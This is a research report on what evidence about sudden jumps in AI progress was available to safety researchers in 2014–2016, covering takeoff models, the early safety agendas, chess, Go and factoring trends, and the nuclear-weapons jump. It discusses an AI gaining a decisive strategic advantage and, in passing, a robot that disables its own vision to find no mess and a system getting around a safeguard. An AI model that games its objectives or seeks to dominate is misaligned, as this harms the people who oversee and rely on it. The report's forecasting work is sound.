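# Evidence on Sudden Jumps in AI Progress Available to Safety Researchers, 2014–2016

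## Sudden jumps, fast growth and the assumptions of the early agendas

AI safety is the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The field's first research agendas, documents that list technical problems and give reasons to work on them, appeared between the end of 2014 and the middle of 2016. Researchers were planning for systems that did not exist yet, and the right plan depended a good deal on how those systems would arrive. The discontinuity premise is that AI crosses from weak to very powerful in a sudden jump, with little warning from earlier systems. In that case, researchers cannot practise on intermediate systems and must have the theory ready in advance. On the incremental premise, powerful AI grows step by step out of visible, weaker systems, so researchers can look for dangerous faults while those faults still do little damage.

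Both premises concern the future, but the only evidence anyone had was of how chess and Go programs had improved, how error rates had fallen in image and speech recognition, and how older technologies had advanced. Inferring either premise from this evidence is harder than it looks, partly because people who argued about "jumps" were often arguing about different things.

### Four claims that look alike

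The most modest claim is that there was a discontinuity, meaning that progress on some measure came well ahead of the earlier trend. The measure might be a chess program's rating or the energy in a kilogram of explosive. A discontinuity in one measure does not show whether anything else changed.

Growth can be fast without a sudden jump. A quantity that doubles every month grows very quickly, but if it has always doubled every month, it is exactly on trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay written after 2016, illustrates this with world economic output over ten thousand years. On the scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden, yet the whole series fits a single hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The essay takes its definition from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects powerful AI to follow this pattern.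 He expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. Fast continuous growth therefore still gives warning, though perhaps not much. In 2014 the usual contrast was between "fast" and "slow", and a prediction of fast progress from those years is not necessarily a prediction of a jump.

Another possible source of sudden jumps is feedback, in which AI does some of the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2008 that such a loop should either fizzle or explode, because anything in between would require diminishing returns at exactly the right rate. But Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, gave an example of a weak loop. She imagined Google making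 its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff search too, for perhaps 0.5% of their working hours, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This is a real feedback loop, but hardly anyone would notice it. The multiplier rises as machines take over more of the research, but it can rise gradually. Feedback is therefore a good reason to expect fast growth at some stage, but predicting a jump also requires the claim that the loop switches on abruptly.

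The last claim, local takeoff, is that one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. A jump doesn't guarantee this, because rivals may copy the new method within weeks, and a local takeoff can also happen without a jump. If ability doubles every month on a smooth curve, a project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. If ability doubles every two years, the same lead makes it only about 19% more capable. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected growth to turn explosive once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. He argued that this growth raises the chance that the leading project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, "even if the takeoff is not fast".

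### Measuring a jump

Anyone can call a result a breakthrough. To say how big it was, one has to compare it with the progress people could have expected anyway. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace led, worked out a way of doing this for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The unit is years of past progress:

discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last level)

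In AI Impacts' example, a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so the example falls just short of large. It separately labels a jump "robust" if the old trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of it, which AI Impacts admits is a matter of judgement. The project first published the investigation in February 2015 and last revised it substantially in April 2020, so nobody writing an agenda in 2016 had the finished results.

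The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. Had the old trend been 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 would have been ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 5 years and too small for AI Impacts to record. A field that is already moving quickly is therefore less likely to produce a large discontinuity, even when its results startle people. The size also depends on the shape of the trend. If an analyst reads those 2 units a year as steady percentage growth of about a third of one per cent, the climb from 600 to 800 would have taken some 86 years, and the discontinuity falls to 81 years. An analyst can usually tell a straight line from a curve with a century of data, but is mostly guessing with only two or three years of it, which is all that some AI benchmarks had.

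Games need one more tool, since playing strength has no natural unit. The Elo rating supplies one. If players A and B have ratings a and b, the score A can expect from a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Where draws are rare, as in Go, E is effectively the probability of winning. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1 and E = 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, which means ten wins in eleven games. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so a 400-point gap means the same odds between two beginners as between two champions. Progress can therefore be described as a trend in points per year. If the best programs had been gaining 50 points a year, and this year's best was rated 400 points above last year's, that would be eight years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of seven years.

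### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, which leaves time for institutions to adapt. A moderate one takes months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, so people can rely only on preparations they have already made. Bostrom writes of the fast case in *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

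Behind the three speeds is a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. He expects it to rise faster after the crossover, his term for the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He is less sure about recalcitrance, but says it might be low because a project could buy much more hardware, or the AI could read what human civilization has already written.

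It helps to see what the equation does by itself. Let outsiders supply a constant effort E, let the system add effort in proportion to its own intelligence I, and hold recalcitrance R fixed:

dI/dt = (E + cI) ÷ R

The curve does not change abruptly at crossover, when cI equals E. Growth accelerates exponentially both before and after that point because the feedback term is present from the start. This is fast growth with feedback but without a discontinuity. A jump requires an abrupt change on the right-hand side of the equation: c could rise suddenly at some threshold of ability, or R could fall suddenly. The curve Bostrom drew to illustrate his model does bend sharply at two points, human level and crossover. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* objects to these bends on the grounds that AI somewhat below human level should already speed up research somewhat, so the acceleration should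 start earlier and look smoother.

Bostrom describes one way recalcitrance could collapse. If human-level AI is waiting on one key insight while everything else is ready, finding that insight could take a system from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. This is the discontinuity premise, which he presents as a possibility. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a later essay, calls the idea that one insight would be enough "grossly implausible" and cites sixty years of slow but steady AI research against it. That record is evidence against a jump, but weaker evidence than the essay suggests, because a field missing one crucial insight may also look steady until it finds it.

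Bostrom takes a firmer position on speed. He concludes his chapter by judging that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely", though a slow one remains possible. Readers who remember him as predicting an overnight takeoff tend to forget the word "medium", which covers anything up to several years.

Grace set out the argument in ten steps, several of them assumptions that Bostrom's chapter leaves unstated. When a system reaches human level, the effort to improve it rises while recalcitrance falls or stays the same, so the system reaches crossover within minutes to years. After that, effort grows with the system's own ability, recalcitrance still doesn't rise much, and superintelligence follows within minutes to years. Grace did not think the argument held. She thought the step most open to dispute was the claim that, before crossover, a high ratio of effort to recalcitrance must either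 produce explosive growth or mean that crossover is near. She looked for an ordinary case where effort had surged and chose renewable energy, whose public funding rose steeply around 1980. The measures of technical progress she found bore surprisingly little relation to the funding. One technology is a small sample, as she acknowledged, but Bostrom's chapter has no comparable figures to support the argument.

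One objection in the discussion below her post was that an AI able to read at enormous speed would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. If developers use such easy gains as soon as they can, few will remain when AI reaches that level. The reply was that weaker systems might not be able to read in the relevant sense at all, but this only moves the jump to another point, where it needs just as much explanation.

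Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), presented Grace's doubts alongside two others. The economist Robin Hanson denied that a single project could improve so much faster than everyone else, which is an objection to local takeoff. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI research might run into exponentially growing complexity, in which case the feedback would die out. Brundage concluded that the book "hardly settles the issue" but that a rapid intelligence explosion deserved serious study.

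Bostrom measures the speed of takeoff from the point at which AI reaches human level. A three-day takeoff could follow thirty years of gradual, public, well-measured progress, and the incremental premise would then be true for most of the time in which safety researchers do their work. A forecast of fast takeoff therefore does not by itself imply the discontinuity premise, which also concerns the years before human-level AI.

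### What the agendas assume about pace

MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, released its agenda on 23 December 2014 with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, has a reputation as a research programme based on the premise of discontinuous AI progress. Most of its problems are mathematical, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how it should assign probabilities to logical statements it has not had time to prove.

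Soares and Fallenstein write less about the pace of AI progress than that reputation suggests. They cite Good's intelligence explosion, and Bostrom's view that one is especially likely if an AI can acquire hardware or improve its own software. They expect that people may build a generally intelligent system that then creates or becomes a superintelligent one. They therefore describe feedback explicitly, but they give no date, and write that the work should help whether smarter-than-human systems arrive "in ten years or in one hundred years". They also don't forecast a jump in what AI systems can do. Their closest statement to such a forecast is a warning that someone might understand intelligence well enough in practice to set off an explosion before anyone has the theory to make the result safe.

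Soares and Fallenstein want theory before application, and they compare their task to Claude Shannon's account of chess as a search through a tree of moves, which came before good chess programs. They argue that testing plus a gut feeling is not good enough where a mistake could be catastrophic, and that a system built from poorly understood heuristics could work for reasons nobody grasps. Readers infer from this order of work that they also assume a sudden jump, on the grounds that someone who expected a long run of instructive weaker systems would study those first. The inference is reasonable, but a person could accept the stated argument, which is about stakes, and expect a takeoff lasting forty years. A slow takeoff would make the work less urgent and weaken the fear of having to "come up with all the relevant theory at the last minute".

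The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded to reduce large-scale risks, held a conference on AI in 2015 that produced a research agenda and an open letter. In the published version of the agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark report "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily". They also describe an economic feedback loop in which, once a technique makes money, small improvements are worth large sums, which pay for more research. Near the end, they present the intelligence explosion as a subject for research. They quote a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which met in 2008–09 and reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion but still wanted it studied.

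That is the closest any of the agendas comes to explicitly assuming incremental progress, but "progressing steadily" describes the present and doesn't rule out a break later. Russell and his co-authors also recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. They use the story to show that confident denials can soon prove wrong. The story also describes a sudden advance, but they don't draw a lesson from that.

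In August 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview that treats how quickly AI would go from subhuman to superhuman ability as highly uncertain. Its only evidence on this is chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of strong human players to beating all of them. GiveWell still thought that progress might be surprisingly rapid and leave society underprepared, and it favoured preparing under uncertainty rather than assuming either fast or slow progress.

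The tone had changed by June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six authors included Christiano, and most of them worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. They open with rapid progress in computer vision, video games, autonomous vehicles and Go. They mention superintelligence mainly to set it aside, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Their running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. For each of their five problems, they propose experiments that a laboratory could run immediately.

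In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues assume that future systems will be enough like modern machine learning for present experiments to teach something about them. They do not forecast the pace of progress. People often read the paper as assuming incremental progress, and with some reason, because it expects its problems to grow more important as capabilities advance and systems become more autonomous. That makes sense only if today's problems carry over to future machines. But they could carry over even if a machine-learning system leapt fifty years ahead of trend, whereas a slow, smooth shift to a wholly different kind of AI would undermine the assumption. Amodei and colleagues contrast their work with MIRI's on similar grounds, describing MIRI's as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning, without accusing MIRI of being wrong about takeoff.

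MIRI moved in the same direction that year. Its second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), covers eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, many of which already interested the wider field. This shift is weak evidence that MIRI had changed its view of takeoff, because it could take up nearer-term problems without doing so.

### The evidence in order of date

- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
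- **2012:** Four research groups jointly report that deep networks beat the older methods in speech recognition.
- **2013:** Grace publishes a survey, for MIRI, of progress in six areas of algorithms, chess and Go among them.
- **February 2015:** AI Impacts publishes the first version of its study of jumps in past technologies.
- **December 2015:** Baidu researchers describe Deep Speech 2, a single deep-learning design that recognises both English and Mandarin.
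- **January 2016:** DeepMind reveals that its program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 the previous October.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion by the count in *Superintelligence FAQ*, by four games to one.
- **October 2016:** Microsoft researchers report matching professional transcribers on a standard test of telephone conversation.

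## Chess, Go and other algorithms before deep learning

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was probably the widest collection of figures on AI progress that safety researchers had in 2014. MIRI published this technical report in August 2013, sixteen months before it released its research agenda. Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, gathered records of how quickly algorithms had improved at chess, Go, factoring and several other tasks. She concluded that improvement was mostly incremental and followed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". On its face, this supports the incremental premise, although readers most associate MIRI's agenda with the opposite premise.

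### Why MIRI wanted the numbers

In the announcement *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI said it wanted to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", its name for the question of how much more ability an AI gains from each round of effort to improve it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wanted each side of the debate over this question to commit to an explicit curve of returns on investment, so that historical evidence could prove it wrong. He included chess programs in that evidence.

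Grace reasoned that once the smartest minds are software, they can improve as fast as their algorithms can, so the past rate of algorithmic improvement gives a first guess at how fast AI will improve. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. She held this estimate loosely, since AI researchers might be far more productive than human ones and would attract far more money. She also wanted to know whether progress was smooth or came in jumps. Big jumps in the record would suggest an abrupt transition, and if a new insight delivered its gains all at once, a lucky group could get well ahead of its rivals.

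Grace called the report "a collection of first glances". She picked areas where improvement is easy to measure and used what data she could find in competition results, rating lists from archived web pages, lecture slides, and emails from people in the field. Nearly all of the data is about results, and hardly anyone had recorded how many hours of work went into a chess program. She therefore assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays fairly stable over a few years and that a sudden change in results needs some other explanation.

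Grace acknowledged that the published cases probably show faster improvement than average, because people write about an algorithm when it has improved a lot. Her physics figures, for example, come from a report written to win support for large-scale simulation. She put more trust in competitions, whose organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results, than in examples picked afterwards. She also expected most of her figures to overstate useful progress, because whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what people actually want. For instance, it is much simpler to score a speech recogniser on a fixed test than to find out in how many rooms, and with how many speakers, it works well.

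### The rates she found

Chess and Go count as one of the six domains. The main results were these:

| Area | Typical progress | Period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | Four decades | Rating lists, historical estimates |
| Go | About one stone a year | Three decades | Handicap matches, online ratings, expert guesses |
| Factoring | About 5.5 digits a year | Since the 1970s | Record factorisations |
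| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | 2007–2011 | Competitions |
| Integer programming | Speed doubling every year | 1991–2007 | Successive versions of one solver |
| Physics simulations | Software gains about equal to hardware gains | Varied | A report making the case for simulation |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Recent decades | Benchmarks, researchers' impressions |

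A SAT solver takes a logical formula of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. SAT competitions supplied the best data in Grace's report, with 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems over three contests. Her summary gives an improvement of 5–15% a year, which is oddly low compared with her own tables. In the tables, the time needed fell by 19% a year on industrial and handcrafted problems, and by 12% or 29% on random ones, depending on whether she compared the easier or the harder problems in each batch.

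Integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities, such as lorries or staff, have to be whole numbers. The yearly doubling comes from a test of successive versions of the CPLEX solver on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware, which isolates the effect of the software. But integer programming came to Grace's attention because solvers had improved so much, and progress in her other optimisation examples was slower and more erratic.

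### Chess, and what happened in 2008

Chess has the longest record and the one most relevant to jumps. Estimates of the rate of progress from different sources roughly agree. L. Stephen Coles calculated that programs gained about 40 Elo points a year from 1960 to 1994, and the year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list (SSDF) gained about 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. By the Elo formula, a program rated 50 points above its predecessor has an expected score of about 57% against it, so a typical year's progress was hardly visible in a single game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in the middle of the SSDF period. The match got enormous publicity, but programs improving by a steady 50 points a year would eventually pass the champion's rating without any jump in progress.

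According to Grace, virtually all the progress after 2006 came in one jump around the end of 2008, when the chess program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Before and after the jump, ratings on the SSDF list drifted down as often as up.

SSDF had changed its computers at the same time, doubling the processor speed, quadrupling the number of cores and moving to a 64-bit operating system. From its list alone, nobody could tell whether the new program or the new hardware had caused the jump. Grace first looked at two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had kept their hardware the same. Both showed a large jump at about the same date, so a good part of the rise must have come from Rybka. She then looked at the other programs on the SSDF list, which gained 120 points on average, though most of them had not changed. The SSDF jump was also roughly 120 points larger than the jumps on the other lists,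 so that part of the rise came from the hardware.

Grace also tried to account for the 120 points by estimating the effect of each change separately. Comparisons between versions of Rybka suggested that the 64-bit system added about 30 points and each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60. The number of cores doubled twice, so these changes alone would add 90 to 150 points, leaving at most 30 for the faster processors. Grace thought this was close to the folklore on chess forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. It isn't very close, and the gap gives a fair idea of how rough all estimates of hardware's contribution are.

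The jump did not put chess far ahead of where it would otherwise have been. On the CCRL list, the best comparable program of 2013 was rated 256 points above the best of 2006 on equal hardware, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. If software normally supplied 25 of the 50 points gained each year, software progress over those seven years was somewhat faster than usual, and nearly all of the gain came in a single year.

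AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later check using ratings up to 2018, fitted a straight line to the SSDF ratings from 1984 onwards and found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate. It put the 2008 jump at four years, or 200 points at 50 points a year, and the new hardware could account for more than half of those points. CEGT's ratings, on unchanged hardware, also jumped by about 200 points, which would put Rybka about three years ahead of trend. Both estimates are well below what AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. The check is not fully independent, because it uses the same Wikipedia list of SSDF leaders that Grace used, and AI Impacts did not verify that list.

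No chess program in the record came close to reaching the ten-year threshold in a single year. That would have required a gain of 550 rating points, enough to score about 96% against the previous year's best program.

Chess also offered a small test of whether one project can stay ahead. By 2013 the top-rated program was Houdini, and its developer, Robert Houdart, said much of its strength came from ideas in two open-source programs, IPPOLIT and Stockfish. So rivals had overtaken Rybka within five years, helped by published code. Grace looked for the burst of progress that open source was supposed to have brought but couldn't find it in the ratings, which had been flat since 2008. Sharing code seems to have helped other programs catch up more than it improved the best ones.

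### One stone a year in Go

The Go record is patchier. Until 2000, the best programs could compete for the Ing prizes by playing strong human players in their early teens, with a handicap in the program's favour. The handicap programs needed to win shrank by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another time it did not change for three years. At a rate of one stone a year, a four-stone gain in one year is a discontinuity of three years, about the size of Rybka's. Part of the unevenness arose because the contest could only measure progress in steps of two stones.

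Later figures come from KGS, an internet Go server where programs play people and earn ratings. A version of the program Zen improved there by nearly one dan a year. At that rate, the strong amateur programs of 2013 would reach professional level within a few years. For the period before KGS, Grace also used estimates from the computer Go community, including those of David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs and warned that the data from those years were poor.

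Most of these programs were written by one person, a pair, or a university group. The one-stone trend therefore reflects what a few small teams achieved while computers got faster. It doesn't show how much Go programs would improve with a much larger effort.

### Factoring

Factoring means splitting a large number into the primes that multiply to make it, and some widely used encryption depends on this being hard. Grace found that the size of numbers factored rose from around twenty digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. Her endpoint was slightly low, since LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a French computer science laboratory, includes a 232-digit number from December 2009. Her rate is still roughly consistent with AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017), which gives 4.5 digits a year over half a century and roughly 6 a year between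 1988 and 2009. The biggest advances between records equaled about five years of average progress.

Factoring records depend on money and time as well as mathematics. The computing time spent on them grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress was algorithmic. The trend Grace found did not last. In 2026, Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit number of 270 digits (*RSA-896*, 2026), 16 days after the previous record (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Even with that result, the average gain since 2009 was about 2.3 digits a year, less than half the rate Grace had found.

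### Hardware, software and Hanson's explanation

Grace estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. If faster machines made a task 1,000 times quicker, better algorithms made it quicker by a further factor of about 30 to 1,000.

The cleanest way to separate the contributions of hardware and software is to vary one and hold the other fixed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess program BELLE play each other at different search depths. He found that each extra level added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. Searching one level deeper takes roughly a sixfold increase in speed. In Go, researchers ran the programs Pachi, MoGo and FatMan with increasing amounts of computing per move. Each doubling added about 100 points, enough to win about 65% of games against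 the same program with half the computing, and again the benefit shrank as the programs got stronger. Combined with the known growth in computer power, such results are consistent with hardware supplying about half the progress in both games. Grace does not put it much more strongly than that, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which repeated her range in 2017, added the words "with low confidence".

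The split matters for jumps because computers had been getting faster on a fairly regular schedule, which may account for about half of the smoothness of progress in chess and Go. A project that suddenly buys much more hardware departs from that schedule, as SSDF did on a small scale with its new machines.

In June 2013, two months before MIRI published the report, the economist Robin Hanson quoted a draft of it in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was struck that hardware and algorithms had improved at roughly the same remarkable rate, even though huge companies with huge factories make hardware, while scattered specialists who copy each other make algorithms. He considered several possible common causes and preferred the idea that hardware sets the pace. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but nobody can try most of them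 until computers are fast enough. He later added a variant, in which people already know the better algorithms but small machines cannot run them.

Hanson concluded from this that if algorithms improve mainly because hardware does, there is "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains", since an AI rewriting its own code would soon run short of computing power to test its ideas. He also made the testable prediction that algorithms that run one step at a time should improve more slowly as the speed of single processors levels off, while parallel algorithms should keep improving.

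This is a good argument against an AI that improves itself overnight on a fixed stock of computers. But it depends on a causal explanation that Grace's figures can't confirm, because two quantities can grow at similar rates for unrelated reasons. The similarity may also partly reflect the choice of examples. Hanson cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. That is well outside Grace's range. She discussed what appears to be the same problem and thought its source very likely chose it to show a large speed-up.

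### What a smooth curve rules out

A chart with one point a year doesn't show how progress was spread within each year. If the best chess program gained nothing for 364 days of each year and 50 points on the last, the chart would still be a straight line. Real progress is somewhat like this, since programs improve when somebody releases a new version. The record is therefore consistent with a year's progress arriving overnight. But it is evidence against a decade's progress arriving overnight, because a step that large would stand out on a yearly chart however quickly it happened. The second finding matters more for the discontinuity premise, which requires a very large step.

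The claim that progress is steady holds best for chess, Go and factoring, the three areas where Grace found progress fairly consistent over a few years. In integer programming, some versions of the software brought more than five times as much progress as others. She found the physics data ambiguous.

The SAT results fit her conclusion least well. Solvers got steadily faster on average across many problems, but from one contest to the next, some individual problems took nearly as long as before and others took a tiny fraction of the time. Older records collected by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, are more extreme. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times. The 1994 solver failed to solve another problem in 3,000 seconds, but two years later it took a hundredth of a second. The solvers of 2008 still could not solve a third, called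 c6288, in half an hour. Marques-Silva chose his problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware was used, but ordinary improvements in computers cannot explain a factor of 16,000 in two years.

An Elo rating is also an average, taken over many games. So the smooth curves in the report mostly show average performance, and the sharp jumps appear where someone asked whether a program could do one particular thing. Safety researchers often ask questions like that, such as whether a system can get around a particular safeguard yet, and steady average progress gives only limited reassurance about the answers.

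Another objection is that these problems are old and narrow. By the time a field has rating lists and annual competitions, its researchers have usually agreed on what the problem is and are refining known methods. Work on general intelligence might depend more on finding a new way to frame the problem, after which a fairly simple design could improve quickly. Grace's method adds to this concern by selecting long-established fields, since only they have decades of comparable numbers. The SAT records give the objection some support, because the largest speed-ups tended to come early.

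One objection is that the report can say little about young fields with unclear goals. Chess partly answers this. Its record goes back to the 1960s, when programs were weak and the field was young, and progress was smooth then too. But chess had a fixed goal and exact rules from the beginning, which no account of general intelligence has. The objection therefore seems right, but it comes with no example of a young field with unclear goals making a large jump in overall ability.

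Machine learning was the domain closest to the subject of the later agendas, and the one where Grace had the least evidence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a common pattern in language processing, in which an almost trivial method does surprisingly well, moderate work improves it notably, and enormous effort after that adds very little. In 1979 a graduate student's program for extracting facts from news stories had reached about 40% accuracy, and some 35 years later the best systems were in the mid-60s, though Davis warned that the two figures were not really comparable. He also acknowledged that startling improvements sometimes occur, and Grace's report quotes an email about one, the 2012 ImageNet result. When AI Impacts reposted Grace's findings in 2017, it noted that nobody had updated them since 2013 and that machine learning had generally seen more progress in the meantime.

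## Historical jumps in other technologies

Chess, Go and factoring are only a few fields, and Grace chose them because they had long records. Another way to judge how likely AI is to jump is to look at how often technologies in general do. That frequency would give a base rate, a starting estimate that people can adjust for whatever is unusual about AI. AI Impacts began publishing cases for this purpose at the end of 2014, but two years later it had only a few striking examples and no estimate of how rare such jumps were.

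### Two good examples by the end of 2016

AI Impacts published the first list of jumps, *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), on 31 December 2014, eight days after MIRI's agenda appeared. A case study of nuclear weapons came out the same day. On 9 January, Grace (2015) explained why such jumps matter for AI forecasting. People who forecast human-level AI often measure how fast AI is improving, or how fast machines are replacing workers, and extrapolate. That works if progress is gradual, but the measurements are much less useful if it is abrupt, so forecasters need some idea of which to expect before deciding what to measure.

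Grace also listed reasons some people expected a jump in AI: AI might improve itself, a single insight might prove decisive, nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and intelligence might have simple ingredients. She treated these as reasons to look at the historical record, where she thought big jumps were rare.

At this stage, the list had "a couple of really big jumps", a couple of smaller ones, some uncertain cases and many unchecked suggestions. Grace and her colleagues had usually studied a case only long enough to confirm that progress was abrupt and roughly estimate its rate before and during the jump. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* included AI Impacts, which described the search for jumps in other technologies as one of its two current projects.

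On 6 August 2015 AI Impacts (2015) began offering money for new examples of sudden jumps in technology, which *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) called an experiment. A good example would earn $50 to $500. Ideally it would show more than 20 times the normal annual progress in less than a year, on a measure covering a broad class of technology. AI Impacts guessed that it would pay about $500 for another case as good as nuclear weapons. The offer got some press coverage, and Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported the two large jumps found so far in *Discover* magazine.

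The offer closed on 3 November 2016. AI Impacts' page still listed two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate example.

Fifteen months of paying for examples of big jumps had added little, but AI Impacts had a large backlog of unchecked entries. In April 2020 it was still arranging to pay people whose suggestions had turned out to be right. A reader at the time could easily have concluded from the small number of additions that big jumps must be very rare. Grace later said that she had read too much into the difficulty of finding good cases. As late as 2018, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate "extremely low".

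### Six thousand years of progress in explosives

Nuclear weapons were by far the best example of a sudden jump on the list. The jump was in relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion from one kilogram of the explosive. Early gunpowder scored about 0.5, and the best explosive in 1940 still scored less than 2. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500.

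Grace counted progress in doublings, which assumes that explosives had been improving by a steady percentage. Relative effectiveness had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling had taken at least 550 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings:

log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings

11.1 × 550 years ≈ 6,100 years

The few years that passed don't meaningfully change a figure this large. The estimate of 6,100 years is low because the old doublings took somewhat longer than 550 years. The current version of the case study, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), gives about 7,000 years.

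The choice of trend greatly changes the estimated size of the jump but hardly affects the conclusion that there was one. An exponential curve that leaves out early gunpowder still puts the jump at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A straight line through the same points, rising by about 1.5 units in 1,100 years, puts it at more than three million. The comparison also slightly understates the jump, because AI Impacts used the weight of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons and only the weight of the explosive for everything else.

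Progress remained faster after the jump than before it. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons scored about 5 million, after ten more doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months.

### Why there was no weak atomic bomb

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes most of the jump to physics. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules of energy per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the paper's table, holds 142. The next-highest entry is the weakest nuclear source, the radioactive decay of tritium, at over 580,000. Uranium in a breeder reactor holds about 80 million. Moving from chemical to nuclear energy therefore gave people thousands of times more energy per kilogram.

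A better source of energy doesn't have to produce a jump, though. Grace's counterexample was the jet-powered car. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat the piston cars were only slightly faster, and the big gains came over the following years. Grace thought that critical mass had prevented nuclear weapons from starting out with explosions no better than TNT. A chain reaction needs enough uranium or plutonium in one place to sustain itself, so there could be no series of weak bombs leading up to a powerful one.

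The writer Gwern objected in the comments that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing most of its energy, and the United States later built a weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that a small nuclear explosion can still be very large for the bomb's weight, and that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in the 1940s. That seems right, because uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce. If a weak bomb needed nearly as much of them as a strong one, nobody had a reason to stop at the weak one. Grace's conclusion could then hold because of this scarcity, even if physics allows weaker bombs than she thought.

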